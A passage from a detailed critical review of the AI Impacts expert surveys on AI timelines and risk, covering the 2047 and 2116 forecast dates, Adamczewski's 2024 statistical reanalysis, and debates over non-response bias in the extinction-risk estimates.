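Alexander took the gap as a sign that many respondents have no settled view, which is a reason to discount both dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, says that the contrast between 2047 and 2116 "makes no sense". He can't see how researchers could expect machines to do everything better than people, including AI research, for two generations before the last job becomes automatable. He would use 2047 as the researchers' opinion and ignore 2116, except when comparing it with answers to similar wording in other years.

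The answers about the 30 years after HLMI suggest that the respondents don't believe in the long interval between HLMI and FAOL either, but it doesn't follow that 2047 is the better of the two dates. Mowshowitz thinks researchers were probably "thinking far more clearly" about tasks, but offers little evidence for this. The FAOL group had at least considered five particular occupations before giving a date, while the HLMI group answered without any similar preparation.

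AI Impacts' third, indirect method offers some support for the earlier date. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the way to human-level performance it has come in that time, and the team extrapolates from that rate. If an area covered 40% of the distance in ten years, the remaining 60% would take another 15. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, which Grace and colleagues note is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL.

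But the comparison is set up in a way that favors the early date. The indirect question is about reaching "roughly human level" on the tasks studied in one area, whereas HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers in every area, including the slowest. The projection also ignores acceleration, which would make the true wait shorter. It gives a reason to doubt that researchers see their own fields as a century from completion, but it isn't strong evidence for 2047 over, say, 2070.

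Mowshowitz also suggests that this may be because respondents expect people to bar AI from at least one job. He asks for clarifying questions about what researchers think the automation of all labor would look like, which is a reasonable request whichever date one prefers.

### Which date readers repeat

In practice, most readers have done what Mowshowitz recommends, usually without giving a reason. Adamczewski looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results for works citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Most of the other 13 cited the survey without any numbers.

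Seven papers is a small sample, and Google Scholar doesn't rank its results at random. But if authors who quote a single date were equally likely to pick either one, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of all six picking HLMI. The choice doesn't necessarily reflect bias, since HLMI comes first in the abstract and is closer to what most people mean by human-level AI. Still, readers of those six papers would not learn that researchers who were asked a very similar question gave a date 69 years later.

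News headlines show the same preference. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* leads with the HLMI forecast and gives the FAOL forecast further down. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* puts only the earlier date in its headline. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues are more careful here, despite their error about deployment. They report both dates and the 69 years between them, and warn that estimates differ enormously depending on the definition used.

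### One combined date or two

Adamczewski concludes that AI Impacts should publish a single headline forecast that combines the two questions. Adamczewski argues that AI Impacts can legitimately treat them as two framings of one question because, in principle, they should receive the same prediction. Most people will remember only one result, and Adamczewski considers it "largely futile" to try to prevent this by publishing two. On this view, two dates mostly make it easier for readers to pick whichever suits what they already believe.

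AI Impacts already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects on principle to combining different framings would have to object to that as well.

Adamczewski builds the combined forecast by pooling the answers to both questions before averaging. More people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resamples the FAOL answers until each question has equal weight. The pooling and other changes to the analysis together move the 50% date to 2073. Adamczewski expects that combining the questions would greatly affect how people understand the survey, but is only moderately confident that it would be an improvement.

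One argument for keeping the HLMI and FAOL questions separate is that they have different definitions, and only one includes an assumption about science. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, by contrast, ask about the same event. A date pooled from HLMI and FAOL answers is therefore not a forecast of any specific event. Adamczewski proposes the wording "all tasks or occupations", which leaves open what has to happen for the forecast to come true.

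The combined result also depends on how the answers are weighted. In the raw 2023 answers, the mean chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. The combined mean is 23.5% if the two questions get equal weight and about 28% if each respondent counts once. Equal weight makes sense if the questions measure the same thing equally well, but nobody has shown that they do. If the occupation questions distort the FAOL answers, pooling the answers distorts the headline figure too.

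A combined series would also have been misleading over time. With equal weights, it would probably have shown researchers growing more skeptical between 2016 and 2022, because the FAOL date moved 28 years later, a shift based on two small samples. AI Impacts handled a similar difference in its January 2024 summary by giving a range, writing that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades. That range covers the drops of 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL.

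The count of citing papers supports Adamczewski's account of the problem better than it supports the proposed solution. The preprint's abstract gave the two dates in neighboring sentences, yet six of the seven citing papers gave only one, so publishing both is not enough. But adding a combined figure would not make it any harder for readers who want an early date to quote HLMI alone, since Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should remain available. A headline of "2047 or 2116, depending on the wording" would be harder to quote selectively, and it would show how unstable the answers are, which a single date of 2073 hides.

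AI Impacts has not said whether it accepts this recommendation, and the journal article of October 2025 still gives the two dates separately.

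## The 2024 reanalysis of the timing data

The single combined date was one of four changes Adamczewski proposed in a reanalysis of the 2023 answers. The other three concern how AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers, averages the curves, and shows disagreement. Adamczewski also rewrote the code. AI Impacts published the report on its own site in December 2024, although much of it criticizes the group's statistics.

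Adamczewski rated each change for its impact and for how likely it is to be an improvement.

| Change | Impact | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of responses | High, on how readers understand the results | Very high |
| Combine HLMI and FAOL | High, on how readers understand the results | Moderate |
| Take the median of the curves instead of the mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |
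| Use curves that pass through all three answers | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

### Curves that miss the answers

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually misses at least one of a respondent's three answers. Adamczewski checked how large the misses were, mainly among people who had the fixed-probabilities form. The median fit was acceptable. In roughly the worst 15% of fits, the curve tended to match two answers closely and miss the third by a wide margin. The missed answer was always the one for a probability of 10% or 90%, never 50%.

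For example, suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 30 years, 50% within 50 and 90% within 150. The first two answers are close together, so a curve that matches them has to rise steeply, and a gamma curve that rises so steeply there can't then level off enough to reach 90% as late as 150 years. The best fit by AI Impacts' method has a shape of about 7.7 and a scale of about 6.8. It matches the first two answers almost exactly but puts the chance within 150 years at about 99.99%.

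The same problem occurred with the curve fitted to one real respondent's answers. This person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a 777-fold change.

Adamczewski blames the measure of error that AI Impacts minimizes, as well as the gamma curve itself. In place of the squared error, Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², the report recommends the log loss, where pᵢ is again a respondent's probability and F(tᵢ) the curve's value in that year:

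log loss = −Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

A ten-point miss adds the same squared error wherever it occurs. Moving someone from 50% to 60% adds 0.01, and so does moving someone from 90% to 99.98%. Under the log loss, the second miss adds more than 25 times as much as the first (after subtracting the loss that even a perfect fit would have). Fitting with the log loss therefore rarely produces a curve that fits the 10% or 90% answer poorly in order to match the other two.

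This criticism is right if the curves are meant to represent each person's beliefs, because someone who says 90% has real doubt, and 99.98% leaves almost none. But AI Impacts uses the curves only to calculate an average of probabilities. A ten-point error changes that average by the same amount at 90% as at 50%, so squared error is a reasonable choice for this purpose.

Adamczewski also points out that AI Impacts never justified choosing the gamma family, and knows of no strong argument for any particular family. The report replaces it with "flexible" curves, which always pass smoothly through all three answers. The full mathematical details of these curves are proprietary.

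Adamczewski tried the log loss, the flexible curves and two other standard families, the Weibull and the generalized gamma, but none had a dramatic effect on the aggregate. The report calls this somewhat surprising and offers only a partial explanation, that most of the original fits were acceptable. Simple arithmetic explains much of it. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in some year and the rest were exact, the mean would be only 1.5 points too high. A median would move even less, since a respondent whose probability rises from 90% to 99.98% usually stays on the same side of it.

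### The mean, the median and the odds

The choice of average makes more difference. Adamczewski objects that AI Impacts' mean of probabilities nearly ignores how extreme the extreme answers are. One alternative that statisticians have proposed is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiplies the n respondents' odds together and takes the nth root:

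O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined probability is then O/(1 + O). Adamczewski compares the two methods on two pairs of predictions.

| Predictions | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The lower prediction in the second pair is a tenth of that in the first. This reduces the ordinary mean by less than half a percentage point, but the geometric mean of odds by about two thirds. Which mean is better depends on whether the person who answered 0.1% really meant one in a thousand. Adamczewski recommends taking such answers at face value only if they are not just overconfident.

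The method doesn't work on this survey. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer can't distinguish them from those values, and some respondents typed 0% or 100% themselves. A single zero makes the whole product zero, and a mixture of zeros and ones leaves it undefined.

One fix is to cap the extreme values, for example by counting everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. The result depends heavily on where the caps are set, so Adamczewski rejects this method for a headline figure but uses it for comparison. AI Impacts' ordinary mean gives about the same results as the geometric mean of odds with caps at 10% and 90%. Adamczewski finds this odd, because half the respondents were asked specifically about 10% and 90% chances.

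That left the median, which Adamczewski chose for convenience. Taking the median probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Adamczewski believed this was a theorem but had not found a proof. It holds because a respondent's rising curve has reached probability p by year t exactly when that respondent's year for p is t or earlier, so if half the respondents meet one condition, the same half meet the other. With an even number of respondents, averaging the two middle values can make the two curves differ slightly.

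The median and mean differ most when opinion is lopsided, and opinion about FAOL is very lopsided. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the curves give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones, so the mean is far above the median. By 2080 and 2100, the curves form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. By 2500, most respondents' curves are close to certainty, and the remaining doubters lower the mean. The HLMI curves follow a milder version of the same pattern, without the two clusters.

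The median curve therefore starts later than the mean and rises faster, which makes the group look more certain than its average member. The median also gives very little influence to a minority whose views a government would want to know about. If 30 of 100 experts were sure that machines would automate all work by 2040 and the other 70 were sure that they would not, the median chance would be 0% and the mean 30%. When the answers form two clusters, the median can also move a long way if a few people change sides. Adamczewski calls AI Impacts' mean "a reasonable option", and these are good reasons to keep it.

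### The band around the forecast

AI Impacts' graphs show the aggregate forecast inside a narrow shaded band, which is a 95% confidence interval for the mean. To calculate such a band by bootstrapping, analysts repeatedly draw a new sample from the respondents, recalculate the mean, and keep the middle 95% of the results. The band's width depends on how many respondents there are as well as how much they disagree. If the individual probabilities for a given year had a standard deviation of 35 points, the band would extend about 1.7 points either side of the mean with the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023, and about 3.2 points with the 461 who answered in 2022.

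Adamczewski considers this band secondary because the survey is large enough to estimate the mean quite precisely. The report instead shades the middle half of the individual curves. For automation of all tasks or occupations, that half ranges from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. A band containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole graph.

AI Impacts had already shown the disagreement in its graphs, which have included a random selection of individual curves since the first wave. In the January 2024 preprint, eleven months before the reanalysis, Grace and colleagues warned in a caption that the band's narrowing since 2022 did not mean that respondents' predictions were converging. Adamczewski accepts that they understood the band correctly but worries about casual readers. The pale, tangled curves give such readers an impression of disagreement but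 no number to quote, whereas "between 1% and 60%" is easy to repeat.

Some of the spread comes from wording, since the combined graph pools both forms of the question and both milestones. This is still the most useful of the four changes, because it requires no new theory of averaging and AI Impacts could add it to the existing graphs without changing any published dates.

### The code

According to Adamczewski, the earlier analysis used Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code with its output. To get the results, someone had to run parts of the notebooks by hand in an order that nobody had written down. This made the results hard for an outsider to check, even though AI Impacts had released the anonymized data. The new code does reproduce the 2047 date for HLMI.

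Adamczewski wrote a new Python program with automated tests and published it in the repository tadamcz's *espai*. Users can choose between five families of curve, three measures of error and five ways of averaging, and compare the results on one graph. The program covers only the timing questions, so there is still no equivalent program for the answers about extinction and other outcomes.

The analysis is not fully open, because the program gets its flexible curves from a paid online service. Adamczewski stored the fitted curves for 2023 in the repository, so anyone can rerun that analysis for free, but fitting such curves to a new survey wave would require the service. The flexible curves barely affect the aggregate, so AI Impacts could use the new code with its old gamma curves instead.

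### Where the new dates come from

The report's results table compares the combined forecast with the two that AI Impacts had published.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

This table gives 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, but the preprint and the journal article both give 2116, as does Adamczewski later in the same report. The 2110 may be a copying error, since the same year appears in the row above as the 80% date for HLMI, or the new code may produce a slightly different curve. The difference matters little in practice, because the FAOL curve rises so slowly at that point that six years correspond to no more than about three percentage points.

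The 2073 date comes mostly from combining the HLMI and FAOL questions. Adamczewski notes that the new and old methods give very similar 50% dates for each question separately. A rough calculation from the table suggests that averaging the old curves would also give a date not far from 2073. In 2051 the old FAOL curve is at 20% and the old HLMI curve is a little above 50%, so their mean is about 36%. In 2110 they are at about 50% and 80%, for a mean of 65%. A straight line between those means crosses 50% at about 2080, and the real crossing would be somewhat earlier because both curves flatten as they rise.

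The 20% and 80% dates are different. By the same rough method, the mean of the two old curves reaches 20% in the mid-2030s, more than a decade before the median does in 2048. The median reaches 80% in 2103, while the mean is only at 65% in 2110. Adding the FAOL answers, which give later dates, can't have moved the 80% date earlier than the HLMI date of 2110, so using the median must have caused that shift.

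This creates a problem for the report's advice on how to quote the survey. Adamczewski urges writers not to reduce the results to a single 50% date, and suggests saying instead that experts think full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Giving two dates is a good idea because it shows readers that the forecast is spread over decades. But these two dates depend heavily on the switch to the median, the change in which Adamczewski has "very low" confidence. The 50% date, which he advises against quoting alone, is much less sensitive to that choice.

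### How readers took it

The best-known discussion of the report took place on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism. In January 2025, Grilo posted *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* there, repeating the report's main findings and offering a $10,000 bet that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028.

The title is fair to readers who had seen only the 2047 date, since the combined date is 26 years later, but it doesn't fit those who had read the preprint's abstract, which also gave 2116. The later date doesn't reflect a change of mind among the experts either, because it comes from the same October 2023 answers. Those answers were fifteen months old when Grilo posted the report. The HLMI date had moved by 13 years between the last two survey waves, which were about that far apart, so the report was weak evidence of what researchers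 believed in January 2025.

At least a quarter of the experts appear to give a 100% chance of automation by 2103, but most of that certainty must come from extending the curves, because nobody was asked about 2103. The fixed-probabilities form went no higher than 90%, and the last year on the fixed-years form was 2063 for HLMI and 2073 for FAOL. Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show that fewer than 15% of the fixed-years group gave 100% even for those years. Someone who gives a 90% chance within 20 years will usually have a curve that is indistinguishable from 100% after 80 years. One commenter who noticed the 2103 figure doubted that these people were really experts, and Grilo agreed that it was too high and assumed they were overconfident.

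The exchange shows a risk in both the new graph and the old one. Shading the middle half of the fitted curves makes them look like a record of what people said, so readers may argue with opinions that no respondent expressed. Adamczewski had given a milder version of this warning, calling "the median expert thinks" a big simplification.

### What AI Impacts adopted

AI Impacts welcomed the report. Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author of the survey paper, announced it on the AI Impacts blog on December 16, 2024, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Weinstein-Raun credited the report with "several improvements over the earlier analysis" and was even more enthusiastic about the open code. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use that code for future waves of the survey.

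The journal article came out ten months later without any of the four changes. Grace and colleagues still fit gamma curves, take the mean of the individual curves, and report HLMI and FAOL as separate headlines. Their main graph still shows the 95% confidence band and a random subset of forecasts, and its caption about the thinner band is nearly the same. They don't cite the reanalysis, although their reference list includes web pages they visited between January and May 2025, after the reanalysis appeared.

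They don't say why they kept the old method, but there are two obvious possible reasons. They had preregistered the analysis of the 2023 survey, or filed a plan for it in advance, and changing the method afterwards would have weakened that safeguard. The article also compares 2023 with 2022 and 2016, so with a new method they would have had to recalculate the earlier waves, which Adamczewski had not done. Grace's FAQ on the survey's methodology, which AI Impacts published the same month, covers matters such as response rates and the extinction questions but doesn't discuss curve fitting or averaging.

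Keeping the old method is easy to defend for three of the four changes. New curves would have made almost no difference, Adamczewski had little confidence in the median, and the case for a combined headline is arguable. Leaving out the shaded range of opinion is harder to excuse, because Adamczewski had very high confidence in it and the authors could have added it as an extra graph beside the preregistered results.

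The promise about the code applied to later waves, so the journal article wasn't a breach of it. The 2024 wave was the first chance to keep it, and at the end of October 2025 AI Impacts was still describing those results as "coming soon".

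## Low response rates and who chose to answer

No method of averaging can include the views of researchers who did not answer. Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, 21% took the survey in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts gives no rate for the 2024 wave in its methodology FAQ.

Critics care about who responded mainly because it could skew the answers on risk. The survey asks respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for the worst outcome was 5%. According to Grace and colleagues, 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. If people who worry about AI are more likely to take a survey about it, those two percentages are too high, and the median may be too.

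### What a low rate allows

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey by itself. The error in an average or a percentage is

error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure)

Non-response biases a survey only if respondents and non-respondents hold different views. When the response rate is low, the error is nearly as large as the difference between the two groups. Suppose 38% of respondents but only 30% of non-respondents would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The survey would overstate the true share by 6.8 percentage points with a 15% response rate, and by 2.4 points with a 70% rate.

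The response rate also limits how wrong the survey could be. With a 15% response rate, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on how non-respondents would have answered. With a 70% rate, the range would be 27% to 57%. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out takes evidence about the people who didn't respond.

AI Impacts first argues that its response rate is normal. It cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and expected about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Scientists also tend to answer surveys less often than other groups. This is a fair reply to the charge that AI Impacts recruited unusually poorly, but a normal response rate doesn't show how biased the results are.

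### The EA Forum exchange

The fullest argument about the response rate followed Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an EA Forum post announcing the 2023 results. A commenter called lilly, who has conducted surveys, was not inclined to use the results to update any view of what AI researchers think about risk. In lilly's experience, many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk. Such researchers may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently from those who responded.

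lilly held that a response rate below about 70% generally raises concerns about non-response bias, and gave the policies of medical journals as examples: JAMA asks for more than 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%. lilly also found the comparison with other surveys unconvincing. The 26% median is well above 15%, and few of those other surveys can have paid their respondents as generously.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking how large the bias was supposed to be. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, correcting for that would lower the share who gave at least a 10% chance of something like extinction from roughly 40% to about 20%. Christiano thought a threefold or even twofold effect implausible for a survey described as being about progress in AI. The largest demographic gaps were around 1.5 to 1, and an effect of that size would put the true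 share between 30% and 50%.

Christiano also mentioned the "piranha problem", a statistical argument against believing in many large effects on the same outcome. If a person's views on AI risk could double their chance of answering a vaguely worded email, then dozens of other traits should have similar effects, but they can't all have effects that large at once.

Neither side had data on what non-respondents believe. When Grace asked where the impression that researchers were unconcerned came from, lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors. Christiano doubted a twofold effect, citing a general sense of how strongly such things correlate in other fields. The journals' thresholds are rules for deciding what to publish and don't measure the bias in any particular survey.

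Christiano also argued, more convincingly, that non-response distorts comparisons less. If the same kinds of people answer every question, the survey can still show which risks worry them most. Comparisons between waves are less reliable because the pool of authors and the recruitment methods have changed.

lilly had one complaint about presentation: the preprint didn't discuss the response rate until about page 20, whereas papers in lilly's field give it at the start. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues give it on page 16. They still leave it out of the abstract, although they added up front that they took "significant steps" to minimize and evaluate bias.

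### What AI Impacts did to limit bias

Most of the group's countermeasures are older than the criticism.

| Measure | Waves | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Vague invitation | From 2016 | The 2016 emails didn't mention the survey's content or goals. The 2023 emails gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". |
| Payment | From 2016 | A reward of unstated size in 2016, usually $50 in 2022, and $50 in 2023 after a pilot |
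| Comparison with non-respondents | 2016, 2023 | 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents in 2016; 369 and 589 in 2023 |
| Reminders | 2022, 2023 | Several in 2022 and at least four in 2023 |
| Advance notice | 2023 | An email a few days before the invitation, inviting questions |
| Link for people who decline | 2024 | A quick way to tell the team why they didn't want to take part |

The vague invitation is the most important of these for the argument about risk, since people can't easily decide whether to respond based on a topic they don't know about. But invitees could find out more in 2023 than before, because the emails named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier waves, which had by then received a lot of press. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that the linked pages don't emphasize extinction and that the 2022 results page doesn't get to it for a while. However,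 the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes is the second finding in the summary on AI Impacts' page for that wave. Anyone who followed the link could have seen it quickly, though probably few people followed it.

In 2022 the first invitations brought in 8–9% of the people contacted, and several reminders raised this to about 17%, so roughly half the respondents seem to have needed prompting. Survey researchers often compare late respondents with early ones, because people who nearly didn't answer may resemble those who never did. If the late group were much less worried about AI, the survey might overstate researchers' concern. Grace and colleagues don't include this comparison among their checks for bias, although the survey software should have recorded when people answered.

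AI Impacts' view of payment has changed. In March 2023, a commenter on Grace's *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) asked how to think about the 17% response rate. One of the survey's organizers replied that the $50 payment was partly meant to make money a stronger motive for responding than the wish to express an opinion. The organizer thought this had probably failed, because they doubted the payment had changed the response rate much.

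The 2023 pilot tested whether payment would raise the response rate. The team offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%, with about 1,000 people in each group. It sent the first invitations on October 11. By October 15 the paid group was responding at a "substantially higher" rate, so the team offered the money to everyone, including the unpaid group. Grace and colleagues don't report the two rates.

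Grace and colleagues gave a sensible reason for this change. The pilot could also have given some evidence about bias if its respondents' views on risk had been compared with those of paid respondents, since people who answer for nothing are presumably more interested in the subject than people who answer for $50. The unpaid replies from those few days may have been too few to show much, but the paper doesn't report the comparison.

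### Logos and people who declined

The 2022 survey prominently featured the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about extinction from AI. In an August 2022 comment on Zach Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), Markus Anderljung, who had worked on a similar survey in 2019, wondered whether the logo had caused some self-selection. Stein-Perlman, who worked on the analysis for AI Impacts, answered that the group had no data on selection bias and that there was no good way to measure the effect of the logo in particular.

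AI Impacts later described an informal trial from the same wave, in which Grace sent invitations under different combinations of affiliations and logos, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and none. Response rates were similar across logos. They varied more across affiliations, but the variation looked like noise, because Oxford alone did especially well while Oxford together with its Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace was changing other parts of the email at the same time and calls the trial "not a careful scientific experiment".

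Even a careful comparison of response rates could not have shown whether the logo biased the answers. If a logo attracted some worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics, the response rate would stay the same, but the answers would be more pessimistic. To detect that, the team would have to compare the answers people gave under each logo.

Anderljung also suggested collecting demographic data on non-respondents, as the 2019 team had done. AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents in 2016 and again in 2023, but reported no such comparison for 2022. AI Impacts doesn't say whether Anderljung's comment influenced the 2023 comparison.

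The link added in 2024 is the only measure that collected non-respondents' reasons. Twelve of the tens of thousands of people contacted used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. They were concerned about advocacy for slowing AI progress, and about long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Both motives suggest that they would have given low probabilities of extinction, and the absence of such people is the kind of selection lilly had in mind.

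Two out of twelve is 17%, but with so few answers the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to nearly 50%. AI Impacts says the poll suggests that something like 10% of non-respondents stayed away for such reasons, though it thinks even that is unlikely and says the effect would be small. The effect would indeed be small if all of that 10% would have given less than 5% and everyone else resembled the respondents, since the 38% would fall to 35% and the 58% to 53%.

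### Who the respondents were

To compare respondents with non-respondents, the team looked people up in public sources such as academic websites. Grace and colleagues reported the results of the 2016 comparison in their paper on that year's survey.

| Characteristic | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5% of respondents, 10% of non-respondents | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
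| Work in industry | Not compared | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Citations | Average of 2,741 for respondents, 4,528 for non-respondents | People with at least 1,000 were 69% as likely to respond as the average |
| Asia | 31% of respondents, 34% of non-respondents | 84% as likely to respond as the average |
| Seniority | 8.6 years in the field for respondents, 11.1 for non-respondents | Compared, but no figure given |

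Grace and colleagues called the differences between respondents and non-respondents small for the 2016 survey. The regional differences were small, but respondents had about 40% fewer citations on average and two and a half years' less experience, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues also don't explain why the comparison includes 406 respondents when the survey had 352.

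The 2023 pattern is similar. Senior researchers and those in industry were less likely to answer, as one would expect if $50 means less to them and their time is scarcer. Grace and colleagues write in the journal article's abstract that most groups responded at similar rates. That is generous, since three of the five characteristics they compared show a gap of 30% or more.

Underrepresentation of a group skews the results only if its members hold different views from other respondents. Suppose a fifth of respondents worked in industry, as in 2016. A ratio of 61% would then mean that the true proportion was about 31%, or 11 points higher. If industry researchers were 10 points less likely than others to give extinction-level outcomes a 10% chance, correcting for their underrepresentation would lower the overall figure by only about one point.

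The answers suggest that differences between groups are modest. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both industry and academia. Among people with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents and 48% of those with twenty or more years in their field. Women gave lower probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. Respondents from Asia gave higher chances of extinction, so correcting for their lower response rate would slightly raise the survey's estimate of that risk.

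Joshua Blake, another commenter in the 2024 exchange, asked AI Impacts to weight the answers so that each group counted in proportion to its real size. Blake expected this to have only a small effect, and the figures above suggest the same. The journal article doesn't include a weighted result, but one would still be worth adding because it would let AI Impacts answer the demographic part of the criticism in one line.

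Weighting can't solve the larger problem, which is that the people in a group who answered may differ from those who didn't. We can't infer from a median of 5% among the industry researchers who answered what the others think.

### How the FAQ reports the gaps

Grace and colleagues call the gap for industry researchers "the most substantial difference between the groups". The FAQ does not include that figure. In it, AI Impacts gives the 66% figure for women and says that, aside from gender, the main group that differed substantially in both response rate and opinion was people who had studied in Asia.

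That sentence is accurate as written, because the industry researchers who answered gave much the same opinions as the academics. The FAQ also mentions elsewhere that respondents in industry had a median of at least 5%. But it tells readers only that the survey underrepresents women, who are a tenth of the field, and people from Asia, whose absence makes the results less alarming, and doesn't mention that people working in industry were the most underrepresented group. This is an odd omission from a page meant to correct misunderstandings about the method, especially as the underrepresentation probably does little harm to the results.

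### People who dropped out

In the FAQ, AI Impacts also answers the worry that many people abandoned the survey partway through, perhaps because questions about extinction annoyed them. For 2023 its answer is convincing, since 2,650 of the 2,778 respondents (95%) finished. Even if those who dropped out were the least worried of all, the median estimate of extinction risk would still be 5%.

The same answer doesn't work for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 people who started the survey (73%) finished it. AI Impacts says the FAQ discusses the 2023 wave and that the others were very similar, but the 2022 wave differed in this respect. Only 559 people answered the 2022 question about the long-run effects of HLMI. If the other 24% had all been less worried than those who answered, the median for everyone who started would be the 34th percentile of the recorded answers. That could be well below the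 recorded median of 5%, since a quarter of the recorded answers were 0%.

Drop-outs could also affect the apparent decline in concern between 2022 and 2023, when the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. If everyone who left before answering would have given less than 10%, the share among all who started would be 36% in 2022 and 37% in 2023. There is no evidence that the people who left in 2022 were unworried, and many may just have run out of time. But completion rates differed enough between the two years that the decline is less certain than the published comparison suggests. AI Impacts doesn't explain why so many more people finished in 2023.

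Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. AI Impacts considers the possible bias from this small, because they could see at most three pages of questions and only the third mentioned human extinction. If all of them had left because they were skeptical, which is an extreme assumption, the 58% would fall below half, to 49%.

### How much selection it would take

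A simple calculation shows how strong the selection would have to be to change the main results. It is this reference's own and comes from neither AI Impacts nor its critics. Call people worried if they would give extremely bad outcomes at least some chosen probability, and suppose they are r times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. If p is the true share of worried people, the share the survey observes is

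s = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

Solving for p gives the true share that lies behind an observed one:

p = s / (s + r(1 − s))

| How many times as likely worried people are to answer (r) | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.25 | 33% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 32% |

The 58% falls to half when r is about 1.4, and the median could then be below 5%. With an overall response rate of 15%, an r of 1.4 means that about 17% of worried researchers answered and about 13% of the others did. A difference that small could easily arise if worried researchers found the invitation a little more interesting than others did.

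Christiano's estimate of a plausible effect, 1.5 to 1, is slightly larger than this. So Christiano can be right that a twofold effect is unlikely, and lilly can still be right to doubt that most AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more. In their summary of results, Grace and colleagues are careful to attribute that view to a majority of participants. In an appendix they go further and say there is robust evidence that a majority of AI researchers saw a "nontrivial risk" of extinction or a similar catastrophe.

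Whether the appendix is right depends on what counts as nontrivial. In 2022, 75% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above zero. For the true share to be as low as half, those researchers would have to be three times as likely to answer as researchers who put the chance at 0%. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most researchers don't rule out a catastrophe, but much less safe to say that most give it at least a 5% chance. The claim that a substantial minority is seriously worried also holds up. Even if researchers who gave at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to answer as the rest, they would still make up 17% of all researchers.

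If worried researchers were instead less likely to answer, for example because they were senior and busy, r would be below 1 and the true shares would be higher than the published ones. The evidence from people who declined suggests that worried researchers were more likely to answer, but there is very little of it.

### Respondents who had thought little about AI's effects

AI Impacts has a good reply to the suspicion that activists are responsible for the 5% median. The survey asks how much thought respondents have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Nearly everyone who works on AI safety should be in that group. Even if all of them had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 58%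 to 53%, and the median would still be 5%.

AI Impacts looks separately at the 621 respondents in 2023 who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or something similar was also 5%. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote their views on it, and most of these respondents had probably never heard of AI Impacts.

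This check rules out the most damaging version of the criticism, that the result came from a large number of respondents who were already deeply worried about AI, but not milder selection among researchers who have thought little about AI's effects. Some of these researchers find questions about the future intriguing, and others find them silly. If the first kind are more likely to open the email and to answer 5% rather than 0%, the group's median will be too high.

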